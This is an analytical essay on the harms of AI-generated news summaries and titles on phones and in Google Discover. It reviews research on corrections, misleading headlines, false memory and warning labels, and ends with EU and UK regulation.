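A summary can also affect what people do. For *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues had language models summarise online product reviews, then tested how the summaries influenced buyers. The 70 participants read about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Those who read AI summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for those who read the original reviews. Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer of their paper that participants were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more for the same product after reading a summary.

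The paper's abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, they were about 62 per cent more likely to say they would buy.

For the purchase experiment, the researchers chose summaries that had turned a negative or neutral review into a positive one. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports that only about 4 per cent of review summaries did this, whichever of four models wrote them. Some of those may be mistakes by the model that classified the tone, which agreed with customers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time. More often, the summary made a positive review neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. This happened in 6 to 7 per cent of cases for three of the models and 21 per cent for the fourth. The experiment therefore measures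 the effect of an unusually bad summary and provides little evidence about the effect of AI summaries in general.

The summaries were also much longer than headlines. The models could use up to 500 tokens, and an example in the earlier version has 45 words in four sentences. That leaves room for a product's faults as well as its strengths, so a tight length limit probably didn't cause the change in tone. The experiment still shows that people act on a summary's overall impression. A four-word title can also give a positive or negative impression, but the experiment didn't test titles that short.

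### From human headlines to AI summaries

None of these experiments used a machine-written headline under a publisher's name. But the effects Ecker and colleagues describe depend on what readers see first, not on who wrote it, so they should also apply to an AI title in Google Discover, at least when readers take it for the publisher's own headline.

These findings apply best to headlines that are true but misleading. Someone who taps "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" will find an article with real sales figures in which AMD is ahead. Because the figures match what the headline led them to expect, they may not notice that the figures come from a single shop. "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" was false, and the BBC's article contained no such claim. Anyone who opened the article would probably have realised that the summary was wrong, though discovering an error doesn't always remove its influence. The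 summary was more likely to mislead people who never opened the article.

Readers who never open the article may be more common with AI summaries than with clickbait. A publisher writes a clickbait headline to get people to open the article, where they can find at least some of the missing facts. Apple's summaries are meant to let people scan their notifications, and a good one often makes opening the article unnecessary. The experiments in which people read full articles may therefore understate the harm of a misleading summary on a lock screen.

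Very short lines can also affect how people see someone in the news. *The influence of fake news on face trait learning* used invented tweets, each with a photograph of a face and a headline about that person. Participants rated faces as more trustworthy after positive headlines than after negative ones. In another experiment, described by PsyPost, 30 people saw invented headlines about fictitious people in the page layouts of well-known German news sites. One headline accused someone of embezzling tax revenues. The headlines influenced how participants judged these people even when the participants did not consider the news source credible. The sample was small, but if the result holds more widely, a false summary could damage someone's reputation even among readers who distrust the outlet named above it.

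## Does a later correction undo the damage?

In the headline experiments, nobody told readers afterwards that the headline was wrong. The BBC did correct Apple's best-known errors, in articles explaining that Luigi Mangione had not shot himself and that Luke Littler had not yet won his final. Psychologists have studied corrections like these for decades, and they find that a correction usually reduces belief in a false claim without removing the claim's influence. Some people who can repeat the correction still reason as if the claim were true, which is known as the continued influence effect.

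### The warehouse fire

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published an experiment that became the standard one on corrections. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had caused the fire. Some participants later read that the warehouse had contained no such materials, while others never saw a correction.

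Everyone then answered factual questions, such as how much the damage cost, which tested how well they remembered the report. They also answered inference questions, such as "what could have caused the explosions?", which did not mention paint or gas. The researchers counted an answer like "exploding gas cylinders" as a sign that the person still relied on the false claim, and an answer like "electrical short circuit" as a sign that they didn't. In later versions of the experiment, researchers also ask people what the correction said, to separate those who missed it from those who remember it and still blame the gas.

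The number of references to gas and paint needs to be compared with the numbers from two other groups. A group that reads the false claim but no correction shows how much the correction helps, and a group that never reads the claim shows how often people would mention gas or paint anyway. People who read both the claim and the correction usually mention them less often than the first group but more often than the second. In some experiments, the correction did not reduce these references.

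*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) repeated the experiment online with 78 Americans and the original 15 messages. All three groups read the false claim in message 6. One group got no correction, another got a correction in message 13, and the third got that correction and then learned in message 14 that the real cause was arson. Both kinds of correction clearly reduced references to paint and gas. The groups remembered about the same number of facts, so a weaker memory of the report doesn't explain the difference. But everyone read the false claim, so the experiment can't show how much of its influence remains after a correction.

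The warehouse report resembles a day of news alerts, in which short messages arrive one after another and an early one turns out to be wrong. But participants had to keep each message, including the correction, on the screen for at least ten seconds, which phone users don't have to do.

### How much a correction achieves

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with a total of 6,527 participants to estimate how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected. It reports this as a correlation, r, which is 0 when there is no effect and 1 or −1 when the effect is as strong as possible. If two groups are the same size and half of all the participants believe the claim, r is the difference between the shares of each group that believe it. An r of 0.05 would then mean that 52.5 per cent of one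 group believed the claim and 47.5 per cent of the other did.

On average, the influence that remained after correction was small (r = 0.05) and only just statistically significant, so the estimate is not very certain. Individual experiments often find a larger effect. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, corrections often fail to reduce people's reliance on a false claim to the level of those who never read it.

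In an earlier analysis, *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) estimated how much corrections reduce false belief. The average effect was r = 0.35, or a gap of 35 points in the simplest case. The effect was 0.48 for false claims that researchers had invented, but only 0.14 for those already in circulation. Corrections also worked less well in politics (0.15) than in health (0.27).

A false AI summary resembles both kinds of claim. It is real and appears under a real publisher's name, but like an invented claim, it is usually new to readers, who have no long-held belief to defend. Few people had a stake in whether Littler had won on Thursday or would play the final on Friday. A false line about Netanyahu is different because many readers already have strong views about him.

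Corrections may also wear off. In *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024), Horvath, Stevens and colleagues tested a fact-check on 1,841 people during the 2017 UK general election. It addressed the claim that an influx of EU migrants had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. The fact-check showed that immigration had cost the service about £160 million, but that new technology and better treatment had added ten times as much, and inflation and wages eighteen times as much. Three groups read the fact-check, each with a different source named: an independent fact-checker, the *Guardian* or the *Daily Telegraph*. A fourth group read no fact-check.

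Right after reading the fact-check, people's answers moved towards the truth by 0.19 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale, compared with the fourth group. An average of 16 days later, the differences were between −0.02 and 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. But many participants had heard the claim before, and the campaign continued after they read the fact-check. A correction may last longer for someone who sees a false line once on a lock screen, because nobody keeps arguing for the false claim.

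Negative false claims seem to affect attitudes more than positive ones, even after a correction. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effect of both kinds by about the same amount, but the negative claims had shifted attitudes further to begin with, so part of their effect remained. The two best-known false summaries, about an arrest and a suicide attempt, were both negative.

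Researchers still disagree about how to combine this evidence. Chan and Albarracin concluded from a meta-analysis that attempts to correct false claims about science did not, on average, succeed. Butler and colleagues replied in *Nature Human Behaviour* that such corrections are effective. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their analysis, which pooled research on debunking, belief updating and continued influence. Any such average depends partly on whether success means reducing a false belief or returning readers to what they would have believed without the error. A correction that halves a false belief meets only the first standard.

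### Why the old claim survives

One explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction when they need it. Reading a correction doesn't delete the earlier claim from memory. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a theory in which readers store whatever they read, true or false, and a later cue brings back everything connected with it. For example, a question about explosions immediately brings gas cylinders to mind. The correction helps only if it also comes to mind and outweighs the earlier claim.

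This account fits Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that corrections work less well after a delay, when people have had time to absorb the false claim. It also fits the fading effect of the fact-check. But it can't fully explain the results, because some people still rely on the false claim even when they demonstrably remember the correction.

The other explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in readers' account of events. Readers link events by cause, and gas and paint explain both the explosions and the fumes. If a correction rules them out without offering another cause, readers have no explanation for the fire and may prefer a discredited one to none.

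Corrections generally work better when they supply a new cause. Walter and Murphy found that corrections appealing to coherence, which combine the retraction with another explanation, had an r of 0.55, well above the overall average. In Connor Desai and Reimers's experiment, the arson message added little detectable benefit, although groups of 21 and 25 people were too small to rule one out. The fact-check about the health service also supplied other causes, but its effect still faded within weeks. An alternative explanation may make a correction more convincing without making it easier to remember.

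Both theories lead to the same practical advice, that a correction should say what happened as well as withdraw the false claim. "Netanyahu: ICC warrant, no arrest" does both in five words. "Netanyahu has not been arrested" is the same length but doesn't explain why he was in the news.

### Errors that nobody stated

A true but misleading summary is harder to correct than a false one, because the error is in what the reader inferred rather than in a statement that a correction can identify as wrong.

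Rich and Zaragoza (2016), in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, gave some participants a news story that stated a false cause outright and others a version that only implied it. In the warehouse story, the explicit version would be that gas cylinders caused the fire, and the implied version would be that the building had gas cylinders in it. The researchers measured reliance on the false cause by asking about it directly and by checking whether it appeared in participants' inferences.

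In the first experiment, corrections reduced reliance on the false cause whether the story had stated it or only implied it, but much less when it was implied. In the second, the correction came with an alternative explanation, the remedy that follows from the gap theory, but it still worked less well for the implied cause. The third experiment tested whether readers of the implied version didn't believe the correction. They believed it as much as the other readers did, so disbelief doesn't explain the difference.

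One plausible reason is that readers of the implied version infer the cause themselves. A correction then contradicts their own inference, and they may not connect it with anything in the story. They may also have noticed several details that point to the same cause, and a correction that removes one does not affect the others.

Very short summaries often mislead through what readers infer from them. A possible four-word summary of David Kato's death, "Gay rights activist murdered", includes no motive, but many readers will assume one. If a publisher later reported that police blamed a personal dispute, it would be correcting an idea that never appeared in the summary. Google could likewise defend every word of "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", and a correction would have to start by explaining what readers had wrongly assumed.

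Rich and Zaragoza tested stories that implied a false cause, and nobody has shown that a title implying too wide a scope, like the AMD one, is equally hard to correct. Their participants also read whole news stories rather than short summaries. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat misleading omission as less serious than a false statement. "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" is the worse error, but it may be easier to correct.

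### When a line becomes familiar

People tend to judge a claim to be truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence takes less effort to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) reports that other researchers have detected the effect weeks and even months after people first saw a claim, and have found it for implausible statements and ones participants knew to be false.

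Calvillo and Smelter tested whether the effect of having seen a headline before depends on what people were thinking about when they first saw it. In their first experiment, 172 Americans saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. Some rated how interesting the headlines were, and others rated how truthful they were. Everyone then judged the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

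| First rating | Headlines | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | True | 2.65 | 2.87 |
| Interest | False | 2.23 | 2.30 |
| Truthfulness | True | 2.76 | 2.81 |
| Truthfulness | False | 2.27 | 2.29 |

Repetition made headlines seem more accurate to people who had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but it had no statistically significant effect on people who had first considered whether they were true. The difference between the two groups was not quite significant, and Calvillo and Smelter acknowledged that the sample may have been too small. They found the same pattern in a second experiment with political headlines. The two experiments included 575 people in total.

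A glance at a lock screen is closer to the first task than the second, because people check their notifications to see whether anything interests them. A summary can also stay on the screen for hours, so the owner may see the same false line each time they pick up the phone. But one repetition raised the ratings of false headlines by only 0.07 points on the four-point scale, which is too little to call persuasion.

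Calvillo and Smelter describe earlier experiments in which thinking about accuracy helped only when people already knew enough to recognise a false statement. With breaking news, they usually don't. A reader who stopped to ask whether Netanyahu had been arrested could not have told from the summary, and might well have thought it likely, since the court had acted against him that day.

A correction normally has to repeat the false claim to deny it. Connor Desai and Reimers cite experiments by Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky in which corrections worked better when they repeated the claim than when they avoided it. The BBC therefore probably did no harm by repeating "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" in its report of the error, provided that people read the rest of the sentence.

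### The September 2026 memory study

A wrong summary can also affect people who saw the event themselves. Sim, Eiger and Kohno studied this at Georgetown University and the University of Washington in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026). They first tested how well AI models summarise a simple event, then how a wrong summary affects memory.

For the first part, the researchers used two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The clips differ only in the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, five times for each clip.

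Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6 per cent of the central details, and 60 per cent of the summaries added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra vehicles and pedestrians. Each contained between 7 and 21 mistakes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). The models had room for the six words "the car hit a pedestrian, who…" but used it for other things, so a short length limit can't have caused the omission. However, two clips and one instruction are too few to establish a general error rate, and understanding a video is a different task from condensing a written alert.

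In the second part, people watched one of the clips, then returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary and answer 12 two-choice questions about the clip. After attention checks, 328 participants remained. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6 per cent correctly remembered which sign they had seen, compared with 44.8 per cent of those who read a misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing. Participants still remembered the clip in general, since 96.6 per cent of them knew whether it took place by day or night.

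Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that participants' answers did not depend on whether they believed an AI model or a person had written the summary. Their trust in AI and their experience with it made no difference either.

The researchers planted the error themselves, editing AI-written summaries to name the sign from the other clip. The experiment therefore shows how a specific, believable error affects memory, but not how often AI summaries contain one or what effect omissions, the models' main fault, would have.

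The gap of 39 percentage points probably overstates the harm. The accurate summary reminded people of the right sign, which may account for part of the gap. People also read the summary just before the memory test, which may have increased the effect of a misleading one. The design follows experiments that Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published in 1978, also with a stop sign and a yield sign, and they found that misleading information had more effect just before the test than straight after the event. Some participants may also have remembered the sign only vaguely and trusted the text over their own memory, which is a mistake but not quite a false memory.

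Other experiments give mixed results. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports that errors in the police report distorted people's memory of the incident and that actively reviewing the report gave only partial protection. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a chatbot that inserted small falsehoods into a conversation increased false memories, but a misleading AI summary did not clearly do so.

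Sim and colleagues tested false memory but did not test whether corrections work. Their participants saw the truth first and the error second, and nobody told them about the error before the test. This is most like reading an article in the morning and a faulty summary of it on a phone the next day. But most people who see a false notification are hearing of the event for the first time, so they have no earlier memory to contradict it.

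### Can a correction reach the reader?

In all the correction experiments, the researchers showed participants the correction. Outside the laboratory, a correction first has to reach people. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) treats this as a separate problem from the persistence of misinformation in memory, and illustrates it with the mouthwash Listerine. For more than 50 years, Listerine's advertisements falsely claimed that it helped prevent colds and sore throats. The US Federal Trade Commission made the company retract the claim in its television advertising for 16 months from 1978, at a cost of $10 million. Belief in the claim fell significantly but remained high, and 57 per cent of Listerine users still said that its supposed medicinal effects were a key reason for buying it, compared with 15 per cent of users of a competing product.

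That campaign had a large budget and an audience that was easy to find, but a correction to a false notification summary has neither. Most summaries are probably unique to one phone, and the BBC learned about the false ones from people who sent or posted screenshots. It had no list of the phones that had shown the Mangione line. Apple's model writes the summaries on the phone, so Apple may not have had one either. A newspaper can add a correction to an online article, but once a phone's owner swipes a summary away, there is no public page to correct.

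The BBC could have sent a second alert to everyone with its app, but most of them would never have seen the false summary, so the alert would have denied a claim that was new to them. The correction would also have passed through the same summariser, which could have dropped the "not" from "Luigi Mangione has not shot himself", since models drop negations easily. "Mangione unharmed, still fighting extradition" would have been safer because it has no negation to lose, and it tells readers what is happening. But it lacks the explicit denial that seems to make corrections more effective.

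Apple's notification system lets an app replace an earlier alert with a newer one, which helps when the publisher made the mistake. Here the BBC's alert was accurate, so there was nothing in it to correct. A new version would also reach only people who still had the old one on their screens or looked at their phones again.

Apple's remedies in early 2025, including clearer labels and the suspension of summaries for news apps, applied only to future summaries. None of them told people who had believed the Mangione line that it was false. Users' error reports may help Apple improve its software, but only people who have noticed an error can report it, and they least need a correction. Google is in a somewhat better position with Discover because it can change a title on its own servers. But someone who has already scrolled past "US reverses foreign drone ban" is unlikely to see the card again,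 and if they did, a silently altered title would not tell them that the first one was wrong.

How many people a correction reaches can matter more than how it is worded. Suppose that one in ten people who saw a false summary later see a correction, and that it changes the minds of half of them. Then 95 per cent of those who saw the summary have not changed their minds. Doubling either the correction's reach or its persuasive power would lower that to 90 per cent. But doubling its persuasive power would mean it already convinced everyone who saw it, so any further improvement would have to come from reaching more people.

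It also matters who sends the correction. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, and less well when people had attributed the claim to a credible source. Readers of the Mangione summary saw the name of BBC News, so for them the BBC was the source, and a credible one. Apple was responsible for the error, but many readers wouldn't have known that Apple was involved, so a correction from the BBC would be the most effective.

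The correction most likely to reach the reader is the publisher's original text. Someone who taps a false summary and reads the alert or article behind it gets the true account within seconds, under the same publisher's name, with an explanation of what happened. Corrections work best under these conditions. But the reader has to tap to see the original, and the summary is meant to make that unnecessary.

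## Do labels and warnings protect readers?

A label could give readers a reason to open the original, or at least to doubt the summary. How well it works may depend on its type. An origin label identifies a text as AI-written. A general warning covers a class of texts, as in "summaries may contain errors". A specific warning concerns a single claim, as when fact-checkers mark one headline as disputed. Apple and Google use origin labels and general warnings, but neither marks individual summaries as doubtful.

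### The labels in use

Apple first labelled each summary with a small icon, which T3 describes as a couple of lines and an arrow. Android Authority called the icon subtle, and heise online's *iOS 18.3* pointed out that it doesn't look like a symbol for AI. Readers who recognise it know to tap the summary to see the original alerts, but others may think the publisher wrote the text.

Apple put summaries in italics with iOS 18.3 in early 2025. Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad* explains what the italics mean and that a tap opens the full text, but a reader has to find that page first. As heise online noted, nobody could tell from italics alone that a summary might be wrong. Apple did add a note that summaries "may contain errors", but put it in the phone's settings, where people see it only if they go looking. The update also let owners turn off an app's summaries by swiping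 on the lock screen.

When news summaries returned in iOS 26, Apple added a stronger warning. A set-up screen asks owners which kinds of app they want summaries for, and "News & Entertainment" is the only choice with a red warning, which AppleInsider quoted: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Owners see this before the phone has summarised any news for them, so they have nothing to verify yet and can only respond by leaving news summaries off. A false summary may arrive months later, when they have forgotten the warning.

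9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* describes two further additions that appear with the summaries themselves. The phone asks once whether to keep summarising a news app's alerts, with the buttons "Turn Off" and "Continue". Every news summary also has a permanent caption, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", which summaries from other kinds of app lack. The caption is the clearest of Apple's labels because readers see it with the summary and can tap to compare the summary with the alerts.

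Google's label in Discover is harder to find. In December 2025 the cards had no visible sign that AI had written the title, according to Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025). The words "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" appeared only after a reader tapped "See more". MobileSyrup (2025) complained that even then the label did not show which part of the card AI had written. Readers who scroll past never see the label, so it can't prompt them to check the title against the article.

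### Warnings on false headlines

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues tested general and specific warnings about false political news on 2,994 Americans recruited online in May 2017. Most participants saw nine headlines, six false and three true, laid out as on Facebook but with no news outlet named. Some first read a general warning about misleading articles, with tips for spotting them, modelled on a message Facebook had shown its users. Others saw a tag under four of the six false headlines, either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Some saw both the warning and the tags. Everyone rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4.

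The table gives the change in the average rating, compared with people who saw neither a warning nor tags. In the last two rows, the figures for false headlines cover only tagged headlines.

| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning only | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags only | −0.24 | no significant change |
| "Rated false" tags only | −0.34 | no significant change |

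Without a warning or tag, people considered a false headline somewhat or very accurate 29 per cent of the time. The "Disputed" tag lowered this to 19 per cent and the "Rated false" tag to 16 per cent. Both tags worked about equally well whether or not a headline suited the reader's politics.

The general warning had a much smaller effect on false headlines, and it lowered belief in true headlines by at least as much (the difference between 0.08 and 0.12 is not significant). So it made people slightly more sceptical without making them better at telling true from false. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this may resemble a known effect in eyewitness research, where people warned about misinformation overcorrect and recognise fewer true details.

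A general warning made people believe true headlines less, but not when they also saw "Rated false" tags, perhaps because the tags showed them which headlines to doubt. Apple's users get a general warning without tags.

The warning's effects, both good and bad, are probably weaker on a phone. Participants read the warning just before the headlines, while iPhone owners read the red text once, during set-up. The false headlines also came from dubious websites, and Clayton and colleagues removed all source names. A summary of BBC News alerts appears under a trusted name, which may outweigh a warning that the reader only half remembers.

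### Labels that name AI as the author

Readers may treat a label saying that AI wrote a headline as a warning, even though it doesn't mention errors. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this in two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. Journalists or other people had written half of them, and ChatGPT had written the other half from the full articles. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it, from 1 to 6.

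Labelling the AI-written headlines as AI-generated lowered the ratings by 0.17 points on average. Labelling false headlines as false lowered them by 0.56 points, about three times as much, so people don't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so, like Clayton's general warning, it didn't help readers pick out the false ones. It had the same effect on human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated.

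The label may also have lowered trust in the more convincing text. When no headline had a label, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written versions of the same stories. Lowering trust in AI headlines could be useful if they contain more errors than people expect, but unfair if they don't. The experiment can't show whether they do, because the researchers chose equal numbers of true and false stories.

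The second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, looked at why the label lowers ratings. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style. A second group read that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and a third read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings significantly only in the third group and among people who read no definition. Altay and Gilardi concluded that readers who see an unexplained label assume AI did all the work.

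The label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" is more exact than "AI-generated" because it names the one task the model performed, so readers may doubt it less. But none of the three definitions fits Apple's summaries, because a journalist writes the alert and a model then rewrites it with nobody checking the result. A reader who imagines light editing will trust the summary too much.

More detail about sources can also increase trust. In an experiment by Toff and Simon, which Altay and Gilardi describe, an AI label made whole news articles seem less trustworthy, but the effect was much smaller when readers also saw a list of the sources the AI had used. The added trust is reasonable if the article reflects its sources. But in Google Discover, the icons of several outlets could also reassure readers about a title that none of those outlets wrote or would accept.

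These experiments asked people to judge headlines, and being asked about accuracy may itself make people more careful. Labels have had less effect in studies of what people learn or come to believe. For *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) had about 1,900 Americans read accounts of two historical events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and a student protest movement that began in 1968. Some read Wikipedia articles that the researchers had edited for length, and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the participants learned who or what had written the text from a short introduction, which was much harder to miss than Apple's icon. Everyone then answered three factual questions about each event.

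In a study by Karell and colleagues, people who read AI summaries answered more questions correctly than those who read Wikipedia, whether or not they knew that AI had written the text. The label made no significant difference to their scores. Since the texts contained the right answers, the label didn't stop people from learning accurate facts, but the result also suggests that they would learn a false fact from a labelled summary just as readily. The researchers did not test this, and their summaries ran to several paragraphs.

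Texts meant to persuade provide more direct evidence. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. The arguments moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling them as the work of AI or of a human expert did not change this effect, even though most participants believed the label. In the September 2026 memory study, a wrong summary likewise distorted memory equally whether people thought AI or a person had written it.

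So a label stating a headline's origin slightly lowers people's ratings of its accuracy, but may do little to change what they take away from it. None of these experiments tested a four-word summary on a lock screen, where readers pay less attention to the text and presumably to its label too.

### One label on every summary

Even a label that every reader noticed would have a basic weakness. Apple's caption appears on all news summaries, right or wrong, so it can't help a reader tell them apart. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this exact:

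P(wrong | label) = P(wrong) × P(label | wrong) ÷ P(label)

If every summary has the label, the label can't help readers tell which summaries are wrong. Readers also don't know how often the summaries are wrong, because Apple hasn't published an error rate. If one in 20 were false, a label that made people a little more doubtful of every summary would cast doubt on 19 true ones for each false one.

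Labelling AI text is more useful where it appears alongside human text. Suppose a feed has 80 publishers' headlines, of which 1 per cent are misleading, and 20 AI titles, of which 10 per cent are misleading. Without labels, a reader can only assume a 2.8 per cent risk for every line. Labels show which lines carry the 10 per cent risk, so the reader knows which to check first. Google Discover mixes AI and human text in this way, but shows the label only after a tap. On an iPhone with news summaries turned on, the label is easier to see but less useful, because there is less human text to distinguish from the AI text.

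Apple's instruction to "verify information" relies on readers to check summaries against the original alerts. A reader who checked every summary could catch any error that the original alert reveals, but reading both is more work than having no summaries. A reader who checked one summary in ten at random would catch about one in ten of those errors.

People are more likely to check summaries that surprise them, so a warning would help with "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", since a suicide attempt in custody is startling. It would help less with "Netanyahu arrested", which is more plausible, and hardly at all with "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", which doesn't look like an error. Warnings therefore protect readers least from misleading omissions, which are also hard to correct later.

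A specific warning would avoid the problem, as Clayton's tags did. In The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*, Gilardi argues that labels should mark problematic content rather than all AI content. But somebody has to identify the problematic content first. Fact-checkers had already investigated the stories in Clayton's experiment, whereas an iPhone summary appears within seconds and may exist on only one phone. If Apple's software could detect a false summary, it would be better to withhold it than to show it with a warning. Google could more easily tag a faulty title in Discover, because many people see the same one, but it could also just replace the title once it knew about the fault.

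A general label that states the length limit might reduce the harm from misleading omissions. Readers can infer from "Summarized" that something is missing, but not how much was cut. A label such as "AI title, four words maximum" would make that clearer, but it would be longer than the title, and nobody seems to have tested whether it changes what readers infer.

### Authorship, consent and blame

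Besides helping readers spot errors, labels can show where a summary came from. The BBC complained to Apple because a false statement had appeared under its name, and a caption naming Apple Intelligence at least makes the source of the words clear. Altay and Gilardi inferred that readers assume unlabelled headlines are written by humans. In their experiment, labelling human-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings, compared with no label, by about as much as "AI" labels had lowered ratings compared with "human" labels in an earlier experiment.

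The caption can protect a publisher even if it doesn't make the reader's beliefs more accurate. Someone who believes that Mangione shot himself and later learns that he didn't can blame the right company if they noticed the caption and remember it. Few people could have done so with the original icon.

Whether readers blame publishers is less certain than commentators suggest. Android Authority predicted in December 2025 that Google's titles would leave readers angry at publications. It repeated the concern a month later, after Google had decided to keep the titles, this time because cards for trending topics looked so much like ordinary news stories. These are reasonable predictions, not measurements of how readers reacted, and they come from people whose own headlines Google was replacing.

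Altay and Gilardi provide a little indirect evidence. They asked participants how much they trusted news and journalists before and after the task, and seeing AI labels did not significantly change the answers. However, the headlines had no publisher's name, so participants had no particular outlet to blame. A direct test would show people the same false summary under the BBC's name, with and without Apple's caption, then tell them it was false and ask who was at fault. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

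Labels can also support consent. Since iOS 26, people who receive news summaries have chosen them after reading a warning, and can change their minds at the first summary. That is fairer than turning summaries on by default, as Apple originally did. It is still a weak form of informed consent, because the warning doesn't include how often summaries change the meaning, and someone who would accept one such error a year might not accept one a day. Apple also asks only the phone's owner for consent, not the publisher whose name appears above the summary.

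### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to disclose certain uses of AI since 2 August 2026. Two separate duties determine how far it applies to news summaries. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain both, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

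Providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name, must mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read and provide a way to detect the mark. The Commission lists AI summaries of text among the outputs that need marking, so Apple and Google can't argue that a summary is only light editing. An amendment to the Act gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that deadline has passed.

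This duty does little for someone glancing at a phone, because the mark can be invisible. The shortest summaries may also be exempt, because the Commission excludes outputs that consist of "a short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters", and gives single words, image captions and interface labels as examples. A four-word news title makes a factual claim, which an interface label normally doesn't, but it is closer in length to these examples than to a paragraph.

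The other duty requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission counts text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. For example, a newspaper must label an AI summary on its website of an article about a town council's decision, unless an editor has properly reviewed the summary and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user does not need a label under this duty.

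Apple's notification summaries are closer to the chatbot example, because only the phone's owner can read them, although the owner doesn't ask for each summary as a chatbot's user does. If the Commission's definition of publishing holds, Apple's visible caption is probably voluntary.

Google's Discover titles are more likely to count as published, at least if many people in the EU see the same one. "US reverses foreign drone ban" is plainly about a matter of public interest, though a title about a games console may not be. The exception for human review wouldn't help Google, because the Commission says it lapses if AI reformulates a text after an editor has approved it, and Google's model wrote its title after PCMag's editors had done their work.

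Where Google puts its label could then be a problem. Readers must get the information in a clear form by the time they first see the text. The Commission considers a notice insufficient if people can easily miss it, for instance if it is "hidden under layers of menu options". A notice behind "See more" seems to fail that test for anyone who reads only the title. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

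Neither duty requires a title to be accurate, so a false title with a clear AI label satisfies Article 50.

On 3 June 2026 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed rules on Google's search services. Under the *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026), Google must give publishers effective control over how its generative AI uses their search content and explain that use clearly. It must also attribute their content properly in AI-generated search results, with clear links (SCL, *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*). It may not rank publishers lower elsewhere in Search for opting out. The CMA (2026) gave Google until 3 December to comply, and three more months to offer the controls for individual pages.

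These rules bind only Google. The law firm Steptoe's timeline of the CMA's measures includes one for Apple, but that measure concerns access to iPhone and iPad operating system functions, not summaries.

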